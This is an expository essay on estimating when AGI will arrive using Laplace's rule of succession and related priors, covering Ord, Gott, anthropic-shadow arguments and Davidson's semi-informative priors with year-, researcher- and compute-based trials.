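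As with the die behind the screen, the estimated yearly chance can fall even if AGI is not getting harder to build. Ord (2023) writes in *The Lindy Effect*, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." A population's failure rate can also decline without any change in an observer's beliefs. If some members fail at a high constant rate and others at a low one, those with the high rate tend to drop out first, which lowers the average rate among those left.

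This makes it hard to tell from a falling curve whether the underlying rate is changing. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines curves that plot the chance that an AI system completes a task against the time a person needs for it. Several analysts had fitted survival models to such curves and concluded that a system becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao proves that a mix of easier and harder tasks can produce the same curves even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task help to distinguish these explanations, because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. AGI research has had only one run, so seventy years without AGI can lower the estimated rate but can't show whether the true rate has been falling, steady or rising.

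A rising rate is a serious possibility, since AI research uses far more people and computers now than in 1956. Ord extends the calculation to rates that grow as a power of time, whose unknown scale is uniformly distributed between zero and some maximum. The estimate still falls eventually, but it stays higher than it would with a constant rate. If the true rate grows in proportion to time, the estimated hazard after t years approaches 2/t, which is 2.9% after seventy years, twice the constant-rate figure. If the true rate grows exponentially, this growth offsets the increasing evidence that the rate's scale is small, and the estimate settles at a constant level.

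### A rule that does not depend on the length of a trial

Laplace's rule can be modified so that its forecasts don't depend on an arbitrary choice of trial length. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, illustrate the problem using the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. Ada counts the decade as one trial and gives the next decade a 2/3 chance of being quiet. Byron counts ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. They disagree because Ada's prior gave the first decade a 1/2 chance of being quiet, while Byron's gave it 1/11.

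If the seismologists divide the decade into N trials, the answer is (N + 1)/(2N + 1), which approaches one half as the trials get shorter. In general, after T years without success, the chance of none in t more years approaches

T / (T + t)

Sevilla and Erdil recommend this formula for events that have never happened. The result no longer depends on whether time is measured in days or decades, as long as T and t use the same unit.

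They also tried to reach it from a different starting point. A forecaster who knows nothing about a rate, not even its rough size, should hold the same prior whether she measures time in months or in years. The only prior with this property has a density proportional to 1/λ. It works well if the event has happened at least once: after S events in T years, the chance of none in t more years is (1 + t/T)^(−S). But when S is zero, the formula gives a 100% chance that the event will never happen. The prior puts so much weight on rates near zero that it can't be scaled to add up to one, however many years pass without the event.

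They solve this by adding one virtual success, which restores T/(T + t). They justify it partly as the limit of Laplace's rule and partly by a method that gives more weight to simpler hypotheses. They admit that the virtual success makes low rates artificially unlikely, so the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait. AGI is arguably such a case, and seventy years without success may not be enough evidence to outweigh the prior.

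Their earthquake figures for Chile suggest how much a prior matters when data are scarce. From only the last three large earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives a 62% chance of another within seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 76%. From fourteen earthquakes, the 1/λ prior gives 56%, and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 60%. AGI forecasters have no arrivals to count, so their choice of prior matters more than in either example.

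If research began in 1956 and the forecaster is asking in 2026, T is 70. The chance of no AGI for another 70 years is 70/140, so the median arrival date is 2096. The chance of arrival within ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%. Like the forecast 40/(40 + t), this one has a drift of 2, so it would have given a median of 2016 in 1986 and 2056 in 2006. The median also depends heavily on the start date. If she counts from 2000 instead of 1956, it is 2052.

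### Gott's random moment and the Lindy effect

The astrophysicist Richard Gott reached the same formula without mentioning rates. He assumed that we are observing a process at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of the lifetime that has passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If T years have passed, there is a 50% chance that we are in the first half, in which case at least another T years remain. More generally, the chance that more than t years remain is T/(T + t).

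Gott's method gives a 95% interval of T/39 to 39T for the remaining wait for AGI, where T is the wait so far. This works out to between 1.8 and 2,730 years, an interval wide enough to include nearly every published forecast.

The two derivations match because they start from equivalent priors and multiply them by the same factor. In a second version of his argument, which Ord describes, Gott gives equal weight to every order of magnitude for the total duration D, so the prior density is proportional to 1/D. Sevilla and Erdil's 1/λ prior on the rate implies exactly this prior on the duration. Gott then multiplies by another 1/D, because a random moment is less likely to fall in any particular year of a long process than of a short one. The virtual success also turns a density proportional to 1/D into one proportional to 1/D². Neither derivation gives a usable answer without this extra factor.

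Something shows the Lindy effect when its expected future gets longer the longer it has already lasted. Books in print are a common example. For AGI, the thing that lasts is the period without it. Ord points out that authors use the name for different claims. Some mean only that the remaining time grows with age, others that its average equals the age, and others that its median does. The last two claims are incompatible, because when the median always equals the age, the average is infinite.

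Ord's main contribution is to show that an unknown constant rate is enough to produce the effect. If the rate is equally likely to be anything from zero up to some maximum K, the estimated hazard after a time t that is long compared with 1/K is close to 1/t, whatever the value of K. After seventy years, a forecaster who allowed rates up to 10% estimates 1.4%, while one who allowed rates only up to 1% estimates 0.44%, down slightly from her initial 0.5%.

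Gott tested his method on the 44 Broadway shows running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within his 95% intervals. He also predicted how long 313 world leaders would stay in power, and 94% left within their intervals, assuming that none would still be in office after their hundredth birthday.

These results are less impressive than they look because, as Ord shows, the method is well calibrated across a whole population whatever the true distribution of lifetimes. Someone might guess, in every year of a person's life, that the person will live as long again as they already have. She would predict ten more years for a ten-year-old and eighty more for an eighty-year-old. Half of her guesses over the person's life would be too low and half too high, but most would be badly wrong. The success on Broadway mainly indicates that the date of Gott's paper was a fairly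 typical moment in the runs of those shows. It does not establish that 1/t is the right hazard rate for a show, let alone for AGI.

The assumption that the forecaster is observing the project at a random moment also looks doubtful for AGI. A researcher who used the formula in 1957, one year after the Dartmouth workshop, would have put the median arrival date in 1958, even though she would have known that she was at the beginning of the project.

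An opposite objection might be that people who ask about AI timelines are unlikely to live early in the wait for AGI. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, the Effective Altruism Forum's post of Davidson's report, suggests that the number of such people grows as AGI approaches. If it grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half of everyone who ever asks will ask during the last doubling. Someone who treats herself as a random member of this group should then expect AGI within one doubling time, perhaps ten years, instead of seventy.

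Neither objection applies to Laplace's rule or the gamma model, which use only the probability of the failures under each rate. But the objections remove one reason for adding the virtual success. Without the assumption of a random moment, a forecaster has to justify the low weight on very small rates in some other way, as Davidson tries to do with reference classes.

### A test on mathematical conjectures

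Nobody can check Laplace's rule against the arrival of AGI, but the rule applies equally to other problems that people have tried and failed to solve, and it can be tested on those. Sempere set up such a test in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*. He took 206 conjectures that were open in November 2022 from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics and recorded, sometimes approximately, when each was first proposed.

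If a conjecture has been open for n years, Laplace's rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) of being solved in the next. Sempere then simulated the total number that mathematicians would solve:

| Period | 90% interval for conjectures solved |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 6 to 16 |
| 5 years | 11 to 24 |
| 10 years | 23 to 40 |

He planned to count the solutions after three, five and ten years, and to trust the rule less if a count fell outside its 99% interval. The three-year date passed in late 2025, but his post still had no count in October 2026.

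The length of a trial matters little here. When a reader questioned the use of years, Sempere replied that for a conjecture posed twenty years ago, yearly trials give a 4.5% chance of a solution in the next year and monthly trials give 4.8%. The experiment tests only how the rule behaves after a long run of failures, so it can't test the 50% chance of success in the first year, the part of the rule Davidson finds least believable.

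Another reader made the more damaging point that the conjectures' outcomes are probably correlated, because a new technique or a change in the number of mathematicians would affect many at once. If so, the experiment is closer to a single observation of how fast mathematics is moving than to 206 separate ones, and the true intervals should be wider. A count within the predicted range would still be some evidence that a chance of roughly 1/n is reasonable for old, hard problems. Sempere wrote in the discussion that he now liked the rule a bit less than before, because it may miss the inner structure of what it predicts.

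He also proposed a quicker version that would check how many of the problems on Wikipedia's 2015 list mathematicians had solved since. He left this to someone else, having become "pretty fed up" after building the first dataset.

### If arrival would have left nobody to ask

In every model so far, seventy years without AGI is evidence against high rates. Some people think AGI could kill everyone. If it were certain to, nobody could ever look back on its arrival, so the years without it might seem to carry no information.

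The argument comes from work on natural disasters. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) suppose that a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Half of all histories then have no eruption, and another 5% have an eruption that humanity survives. The eruption therefore happened in only 5 out of every 55 histories in which people are still alive, or 9%. People who took their own past as a fair sample would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

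This factor is larger for deadlier events. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in historical records when estimating the chance of events that would certainly extinguish humanity. If AGI were such an event, the 790-to-1 evidence for a 1% rate over a 10% rate would disappear, because anyone alive after seventy years would find that AGI had not arrived, whichever rate was true.

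Even if one accepts this reasoning, it removes most of the evidence only for someone who is almost certain that AGI would leave no survivors. Suppose humanity has a chance Q of surviving the arrival of AGI, and let s be the chance of seventy years without it. Among histories that still contain people, the share without AGI is s/(s + Q(1 − s)). With Q at 50%, seventy years without AGI still favour the 1% rate over the 10% rate by about 530 to 1. The ratio falls to about 146 to 1 with Q at 10%, and to 17 to 1 with Q at 1%.

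Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the reasoning even for events that would certainly cause extinction. He argues that what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had any other evidence. Suppose Jack lives in the thousandth generation on a planet where any eruption would have killed everyone. His generation exists, so no eruption has happened, and finding no trace of one in the rocks gives him no new evidence. But the existence of a thousandth generation is itself strong evidence that eruptions are rare. Jack should be as confident of this as someone who has seen a coin land tails a thousand times in a row should be that heads is unlikely.

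Thomas isolates the effect of Jack's own survival by introducing Jill, who lives on Mars and was never in danger. She studies the Earth, sees a thousand generations without an eruption and concludes that eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything she knows about the Earth's history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which doesn't seem relevant to the rate of eruptions. So if Jill's conclusion is justified, Jack can draw it too.

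The factor of 5.5 was wrong because it accounted for only one of two effects of Jack's survival. Thomas accepts that if Jack knew the true chance of an eruption, he should expect his planet's record to show fewer eruptions than that chance suggests. But Jack has to infer the chance from the record, and his survival is separate evidence that the chance is low. The two effects cancel out, so a long record is a reliable guide to the true rate.

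Thomas finds a similar mistake in a 2019 estimate of the natural extinction rate by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall. Without any correction, humans' survival for 200,000 years is about a million times as likely at an extinction rate of one in 100 million a year as at seven in 100,000. The three researchers worried that a species may need a long time to produce anyone able to examine the record. In the extreme case where this takes the full 200,000 years, their correction removes this difference in likelihood entirely. Thomas replies that they assumed humans had survived long enough to become observers, when that survival is part of the evidence.

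The most disputable step in Thomas's argument concerns what someone should believe before she knows who she is. On some views, learning her identity should then make her more confident in histories with fewer people, which could undermine even Jill's inference. Thomas prefers to keep the ordinary rule that when you know an event's chance, your confidence in it should equal that chance. Otherwise, he says, we could not estimate a coin's bias without first working out how each result would affect the number of future people. If he is right, two forecasters with the same prior should lower their estimates of AGI's yearly chance by the same amount after seventy years without it, even if one is sure that AGI would kill everyone and the other expects it to be harmless.

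## Setting the starting estimate from reference classes

Two forecasters who agree on the record of failures can still disagree about AGI because they started from different priors. Davidson bases his prior on how long comparable projects have taken. In the simplest version of his model, each calendar year since 1956 is one trial, and the estimated probability of AGI in the next year is 1/(N + n/v), as in the previous section, where 1/N is the first-trial probability, n is the number of failures and v is the number of virtual successes. The denominator measures how hard AGI looks. N is the difficulty the forecaster assumed before any trials, and n/v is the difficulty added by the failures.

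Davidson considered fixing the total number of virtual trials, successes plus failures, instead of the number of virtual successes. If that total is 20, then 20 real failures halve any starting estimate, whether it was 1/2 or 1/500. But the failures should not reduce both estimates by the same proportion, because they would be very surprising to someone who started at 1/2 and hardly surprising to someone who started at 1/500. With one virtual success, the estimates fall to 1/22 and 1/520.

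To choose the number of virtual successes, he looks at what different values would do to someone who started at 1/100.

| Virtual successes | Estimate after 50 failures | Estimate after 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/600 | 1/1,100 |
| 0.5 | 1/200 | 1/300 |
| 1 | 1/150 | 1/200 |
| 2 | 1/125 | 1/150 |
| 10 | 1/105 | 1/110 |

The drop to 1/600 seems much too large to him, because fifty failures are unsurprising when the yearly chance is 1/100. A drop that large would suit only someone who thought from the beginning that AGI was either very easy or very hard. The drop to 1/110 seems too small, because a hundred failures in a row have only a 37% chance of happening at 1/100 a year, and so should lower the estimate more. He settles on a range of 0.5 to 1 virtual successes and mostly uses 1, partly for convenience. With one virtual success, the chance of success within the first N − 1 years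 is exactly 50%, so a view about how long AGI should take directly gives a value of N.

Two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, pointed out that this choice also depends on the reference classes, the sets of past cases he compares AI with. A forecaster could be confident of her starting estimate and use many virtual successes if AGI clearly belonged with one group of equally difficult projects, but she should use few if it loosely resembles several groups that differ widely.

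Within Davidson's range, the number of virtual successes makes little difference. With a starting estimate of 1/300, using 0.5 virtual successes instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 3.6%. The starting estimate matters more, since changing it from 1/100 to 1/1,000 lowers that chance from 8.9% to 1.5%.

### Four comparisons

Davidson uses four reference classes to narrow the first-trial probability. The last column of the table applies his formula with one virtual success and the 64 failures he counts through 2020.

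| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | Above 0.5%; 4.2% or 12% |
| Other major technologies that researchers are pursuing now | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% |
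| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson gives most weight to the reference class of ambitious technologies. Most experts think AGI is feasible, well-funded organisations are trying to build it, and science has a good record of reaching goals of this kind. His list of eleven past achievements has a median completion time of 75 years. He therefore thinks it unreasonable to give AI research only a tiny chance of achieving one of its central aims within a century. In the model, the chance of success in the first m years is m/(N − 1 + m), where 1/N is the starting estimate for the first year. A 25% chance in the first hundred years gives his conservative figure of 1/300, a 50% chance in the first fifty gives 1/50, and a 3% chance in the first hundred gives the floor of 1/3,000. *Report on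 Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter summary, sets a higher floor of 5% in the first fifty years, or about 1/950.

Every project on the list succeeded, so the list shows how long success took but not how often fields with similar ambitions failed. Davidson acknowledges this bias and tries to allow for it in the conservative estimate, but he has no count of the failures, so the 25% is his judgement of how much to allow.

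Other technologies now under development provide a consistency check. If AGI deserves a reasonable chance because scientists are trying to build it, so do the other technologies they are trying to build, and the expected number of successes should still be plausible. Davidson supposes that researchers in 2020 were pursuing ten transformative technologies and that fewer than 0.5 of them, on average, would arrive in the next decade. Each one then has less than a 5% chance per decade. For a field with AI's 64 failures, the formula converts this limit into a maximum first-trial probability of 1/127, close to his rounder figure of 1/100. If he expects fewer than 0.25 arrivals, the maximum is 1/327.

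The check depends on treating AGI like any other technology, and commenters on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* agreed that the framework applies more widely. But the answer changes with the number of technologies on the list, since with twenty candidates instead of ten, each could have only half the chance. Davidson gives very little weight to the precise numbers.

A sceptic might extend the check to the elixir of life or the philosopher's stone, which people sought for centuries. Davidson replies that these need different inputs because no serious scientific field is working on them, the failures go back much further, and there is more reason to think them impossible. By contrast, the human brain already shows that general intelligence is possible.

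Davidson counts two events in which technology transformed work and society: the Neolithic Revolution, when people took up farming, and the Industrial Revolution. Two events in ten thousand years would suggest a yearly chance of 1/5,000. He reaches 1/130 by assuming that such an event is more likely in years with more technological progress, and modern years have far more progress than ancient ones. This assumption raises the estimate almost forty-fold, and two events are too few to test it. Davidson treats 1/130 as an upper limit for AGI because AGI is only one of the developments that might transform society. He finds the comparison somewhat informative because he thinks a technology's impact has some bearing on how hard it is to develop. The comparison also quantifies the common objection that AGI would be too momentous to be realistic.

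The figure for mathematical conjectures comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studied how long notable conjectures stay open. It found that an unsolved conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of research. Of the four reference classes, Davidson thinks this one has the best data but is the least informative, because proving a theorem is not much like developing AGI. The comparison would be closer if AGI depended on a single deep insight, such as a new algorithm. One of his academic reviewers considered the data more relevant than he did, as a guide to how often breakthroughs happen.

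### From the comparisons to 1/300

Davidson combines these figures by judgement rather than with a formula. He favours a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, leans towards the higher end, and would pick about 1/300, "perhaps higher", if he had to choose one number. He calls all of the arguments "fairly weak" and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three in either direction, or more. Varying 1/300 by a factor of three either way gives a probability of human-level machine intelligence by 2036 of between 1.6% and 8.9%.

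His choice equals both the conservative estimate for ambitious technologies and the stricter limit for technologies now under development. It is lower than the 1/170 for conjectures, the only one of the four figures that comes from systematic data. The top of his range, 1/100, is above the 1/130 limit he drew from transformative technologies. This shows how loosely the limits constrain the answer, though it is not quite a contradiction, since he regards them all as suggestive.

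Davidson also says he chose the four classes because he could get a usable number out of each, not because they were the most relevant. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems, the time between the first idea of a technology and its realisation (for computers, from Babbage to Turing), and ancient ambitions such as immortality or flying to the moon. He isn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give. Ancient ambitions would presumably have lowered the estimate, although people did eventually achieve one of them, flying to the moon.

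Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, stresses in its explainer *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) that the choice of reference classes makes a very large difference to the conclusion. The explainer mistakenly gives Davidson's first-trial probability as 4%. That figure is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from a first-trial probability of 1/300. A first-trial probability of 4% would make the chance by 2036 about 15%.

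### The central estimate in 2021 and in 2027

A start of 1/300 with one virtual success treats the forecaster as if she had already seen 300 trials, of which 299 failed. The 64 real failures bring the total to 364, so the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1/364, or 0.27%. To find the chance of no AGI through 2036, Davidson multiplies the chances of failure for sixteen years:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

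That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI.

If AGI still hasn't arrived by the start of 2027, there will have been 70 failures, and ten years will remain until the end of 2036. The yearly chance then falls from 1/364 to 1/370, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 falls to 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. The 2027 figures follow from Davidson's formula but are not his own.

Nearly all of this fall occurs because the forecast now covers ten years instead of sixteen. If Davidson had asked in 2021 about only the next ten years, his answer would have been 2.7%. The chance of AGI within the next sixteen years has hardly moved, from 4.22% at the start of 2021 to 4.16% at the start of 2027, because the forecaster already expected six more years without AGI.

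Her median date, however, moves two years later for every year that passes, just as the median did under the forecast 40/(40 + t). It was 2255 in 1956 and 2383 at the start of 2021, and it will be 2395 at the start of 2027.

The model so far leaves out how capable AI systems have become and how quickly the effort behind them has grown, so Davidson does not offer 2395 as a best guess. When he also counts researchers' work and computing power as trials, and averages over several versions of the model, his estimate for 2036 rises to about 8%.

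### How much pessimism the failures can justify

Davidson concludes from the model that the failure to build AGI so far is not strong evidence for a low chance of AGI by 2036. He says the failures tend to rule out probabilities above 15% but do not justify probabilities below 5%. Anyone whose estimate is below 5% must have believed AGI was very hard to build before counting any failures, or must be relying on evidence outside the model.

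One can test this by comparing two sixteen-year periods under the same prior. The middle column below gives the chance of AGI in the first sixteen years of research, as a forecaster in 1956 would have seen it. The last column gives the chance for 2021 through 2036, after 64 failures. Both columns use one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | First sixteen years, as seen in 1956 | 2021 through 2036, after 64 failures |
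|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 25% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.53% | 0.52% |

The failures sharply lower an optimist's estimate but barely change a pessimist's. With one virtual success and 64 failures, the chance of AGI by 2036 is at most 20%, however high the starting estimate. For that chance to be below 5%, a forecaster must have started below 1/241, which in 1956 meant giving AGI an even chance of taking more than 240 years. The failures do bring a forecaster who started at 1/300 below 5%, but she would have been only slightly above it without them.

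This result depends on two of Davidson's other choices. With 0.1 virtual successes, a starting estimate of 1/100 gives only a 2.0% chance by 2036, and the failures account for most of the drop. He rejects using so few virtual successes because he finds the update too extreme, but someone who thinks AGI is either easy or nearly impossible should accept it.

The other choice concerns the possibility that AGI cannot be built. Suppose a forecaster started with Laplace's rule but gave a 10% chance to AGI being impossible. Laplace's rule gives 64 straight failures only a 1-in-65 chance, so the failures raise her probability that AGI is impossible from 10% to 88%, leaving her with a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2036. If she had started at 1/100, her probability of impossibility would have risen only to about 15%, and her chance of AGI by 2036 would be 7.6%. Davidson's claim therefore holds for people who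 began with the sensible view that AGI was hard but very probably possible. Davidson gives these large swings towards impossibility as one reason to avoid starts much higher than 1/100.

The 5% threshold also applies only to 2021. At the start of 2027, with ten years left, anyone whose starting estimate was below 1/121 will give AGI less than a 5% chance of arriving by 2036. That estimate amounts to expecting in 1956 that AGI would take more than about 120 years, which is not an extreme view. A low figure for 2036 is therefore weaker evidence of initial pessimism than it was when Davidson wrote, because 2036 is closer.

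Davidson thought in 2021 that evidence outside the model favoured lower figures for the next few years, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Astra's results make that a weaker reason now.

### Whether the trials have to be real

Four academics reviewed Davidson's full report: the philosophers Hájek and Strasser, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Joe Halpern. Hanson's *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) contrasts an ideal mathematical paper, whose introduction states all the assumptions, with papers in which the reader has to dig for them. The criticism is partly fair. Davidson's introduction lists the inputs and his preferred values, but much of the reasoning behind the most important input, the first-trial probability, is in four supplementary documents.

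A blunter objection concerns the first-trial probability itself. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, responding to *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, argued that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial". Even if it had, the commenter saw no sensible way to assign that trial a probability, let alone one that had any bearing on all the later trials, and concluded that the prior was "useless" and not even semi-informative.

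It is true that nobody in 1956 made a single attempt at AGI that might have come off by December 1957. Davidson agrees that the trials are unrealistic and argues in an appendix that they don't need to be real. One can forget about trials and look only at the distribution they produce over the total time AGI will take. With one virtual success, the probability in 1956 that AGI would arrive in year n is approximately

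β / (β + n)²

where β is N − 1, or 299 in the central case. The curve starts at about 1/300, has fallen to a quarter of that after 299 years, and then has a long tail. If this is a reasonable way to spread one's belief over the possible dates, it doesn't matter that it came from an imaginary series of trials.

This answers most of the commenter's objection. The first-trial probability then sets the scale of the curve, and a forecaster can choose it without thinking about 1957. Davidson mostly chooses it by asking how likely success was within fifty or a hundred years. The curve is still wrong for the first few years, when AGI had no real chance of arriving, but he thinks this matters little for forecasts made decades later.

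But the defence works only if other reasonable curves would give similar answers. Davidson expects them to differ by less than a factor of two, provided the forecaster keeps the same view of how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure. As a check, he tries a constant yearly chance of 1/300, which gives 5.2% by 2036 instead of 4.2%. A constant chance of 1/100 gives 15% instead of 8.9%, still less than a factor of two. He admits that the argument is not conclusive.

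Davidson's factor-of-two margin could fail under a narrow bell curve. If a bell curve has the same 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research and a standard deviation of 30 years, the chance of arrival from 2021 through 2036, given none before, is 6%, which is within Davidson's margin. If the standard deviation is 10 years, the chance is only 0.4%, because almost all of the probability falls after 2036. Davidson would say that someone who knows only the record of failures and a few loose comparisons cannot justify such precision about the date. That seems right for the isolated observer, but it also means that the factor of two holds only for people who know as little as she does. Anyone with a definite view of when the work will be finished needs a different model.

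One academic reviewer thought Davidson's estimate was as reasonable as any other single figure but objected to giving a single figure. A forecaster would give heads a 50% chance both for a coin she knows is fair and for a coin whose bias she doesn't know at all, so the 50% doesn't show how much she knows about the coin. The reviewer would have kept a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, and chosen actions by how much one might regret them.

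In reply, Davidson illustrated how this could change a decision. Suppose that investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, four imply that AGI is far away and one that it is near. Investing has an expected value of 3/5, so someone who maximises expected value does not invest. But compared with the better choice, she loses 2 if she doesn't invest and AGI is near, and only 1 if she invests and AGI is far away. Someone who wants to limit her worst regret therefore invests.

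## Counting research effort and compute instead of years

In the calculations so far, 1960 counts as one trial and so does 2026, a year in which Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. (Compute is the amount of calculation that computers carry out.) Davidson therefore also tries counting research effort or compute instead of years. The yearly chance of AGI is then roughly

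estimated chance per trial × number of trials that year

Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed, but faster growth in research effort or compute means more trials per year. The yearly chance of success can therefore rise even during a long run of failures.

The table gives Davidson's 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036. The last column combines his high first-trial probability with a count that starts in 2000.

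| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### Why a trial is a percentage increase

Davidson takes his definition of a research trial from a standard economic model of technological progress. Let A be the level of AI technology and L the number of researchers. Then

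dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

where δ is a constant and φ, which is below 1, describes how earlier progress helps or hinders later work. If R is the total number of researcher-years so far, solving the equation makes A proportional to R^(1/(1 − φ)). A 1% rise in R therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage. Davidson then assumes that each 1% improvement has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, which suits someone whose uncertainty about the work required covers several orders of magnitude.

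On this definition, the number of trials in a year depends on the growth rate of total effort, not its size. A field whose total effort grows by 11% a year gets the same number of trials whether it has a hundred researchers or a hundred thousand. So 1960 and 2026 contain the same number of trials only if total effort grew at the same rate in both years.

### Converting the first-trial probability

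The figure of 1/300 was a chance per year, so Davidson has to turn it into a chance per 1% of extra research. (The trial counts below follow from his inputs.)

1. He supposes that 1/300 suits a field of typical growth, which he puts at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. Such a field gets 4.2 trials a year.
2. He sets the new first-trial probability so that this typical field would have the same forecast as before. It comes to about 1/1,270.
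3. AI has grown faster than that. He uses 11% a year, mainly because the number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew at about that rate, and this gives 10.5 trials a year.
4. The 64 years to 2020 then contain 671 failures, and the next sixteen contain 168 more trials. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168), or 8%.

In effect, each year of AI research counts as two and a half years in an ordinary field. This multiplies both the past failures and the future chances, so the estimate doubles instead of rising two and a half times. The estimate also depends on the growth figures. Davidson's sources for the growth of AI research range from 3% to 21% a year, which would give estimates from 3.2% to 11%. If a typical field grows at 8.6% a year, the estimate is 5.1%.

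To use compute instead of years, Davidson has to convert between research and computing power. An OpenAI study found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44 in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, in a period when total research effort roughly doubled. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as equivalent to about five doublings of compute, which makes the first-trial probability for compute about 1/6,330.

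Davidson starts the count with the compute that one dollar bought in 1956 and ends it with the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That training took about 3×10^23 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) and cost around $4.6 million. He counts about 4,090 trials in that increase. He puts the chance of AGI by 2036 at 7% if the largest training run that year costs $100 million, and at 13% if it costs $100 billion. His central figure rises from about 10% to 15% only when he averages in three other versions based on biology, two of which start counting much later.

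### What growth does to the yearly chance

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The number of 1% steps in a fivefold increase is

ln 5 / ln 1.01 = 162

If growth slowed to 20% a year, each year would contain ln 1.2 / ln 1.01 = 18 trials. The estimated chance per trial would hardly change from one year to the next, so the yearly chance of AGI would fall to about a ninth of what it was.

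The yearly chance of success has risen since 1956, even though each failed trial lowers the chance for the next. Up to 2020 there were an average of 64 trials a year. At that rate, a first-trial probability of 1/6,330 gives a starting yearly chance of about 1%. The failures since then have cut the chance per trial to about 1/11,200, but with 162 trials in a year the yearly chance is now 1.4%, roughly five times the 0.27% that the calendar-year rule gives for 2027.

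### When the count begins

Davidson mostly counts from 1956, but he compares four other start dates. Computing power similar to a brain's first became affordable around 2000. The first digital computer dates from 1945, and philosophers began trying to represent reasoning in symbols around 1650. Someone might even start from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. The table gives the chance of AGI by 2036, counting each calendar year as one trial.

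| Counting from | Start at 1/50 | Start at 1/100 | Start at 1/300 | Start at 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

Starting in 2000 discards 44 failures, which again matters mainly to an optimist. (A forecaster who moves the date only after seeing the failures has a different problem, since she is changing the rule to protect her estimate.)

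The last row is misleading, as Davidson notes, because it counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as 2020. He corrects this by weighting each year by world population, economic growth or technological progress, which he measures by growth in French income per person. He scales the weights so that the years since 1956 average one trial each. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 3% under all three weightings. Even with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2, the chance is between 5% and 7%.

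The start date matters more when trials are researcher-years or compute, because past failures are stronger evidence under those definitions. With Davidson's central inputs, the calendar-year rule gave AGI an 18% chance of arriving by the end of 2020, compared with 35% for the researcher-year rule and 39% for the compute rule. For the same reason, the researcher-year and compute rules are more sensitive to the number of virtual successes. Using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the high researcher-year estimate from 15% to 8.8%. Davidson takes both late start dates and 0.5 virtual successes fairly seriously, and finds that their effects roughly cancel.

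### Sixteen years of trials in five

Davidson assumed that the price of compute would fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, or by a factor of 1.33 a year. His lower assumption for spending on the largest training run in 2036 was $100 million, which he called conservative. Both assumptions now look far too low. Epoch AI finds that the computing power a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, spending would rise from GPT-3's $4.6 million to $100 million in two and a half years.

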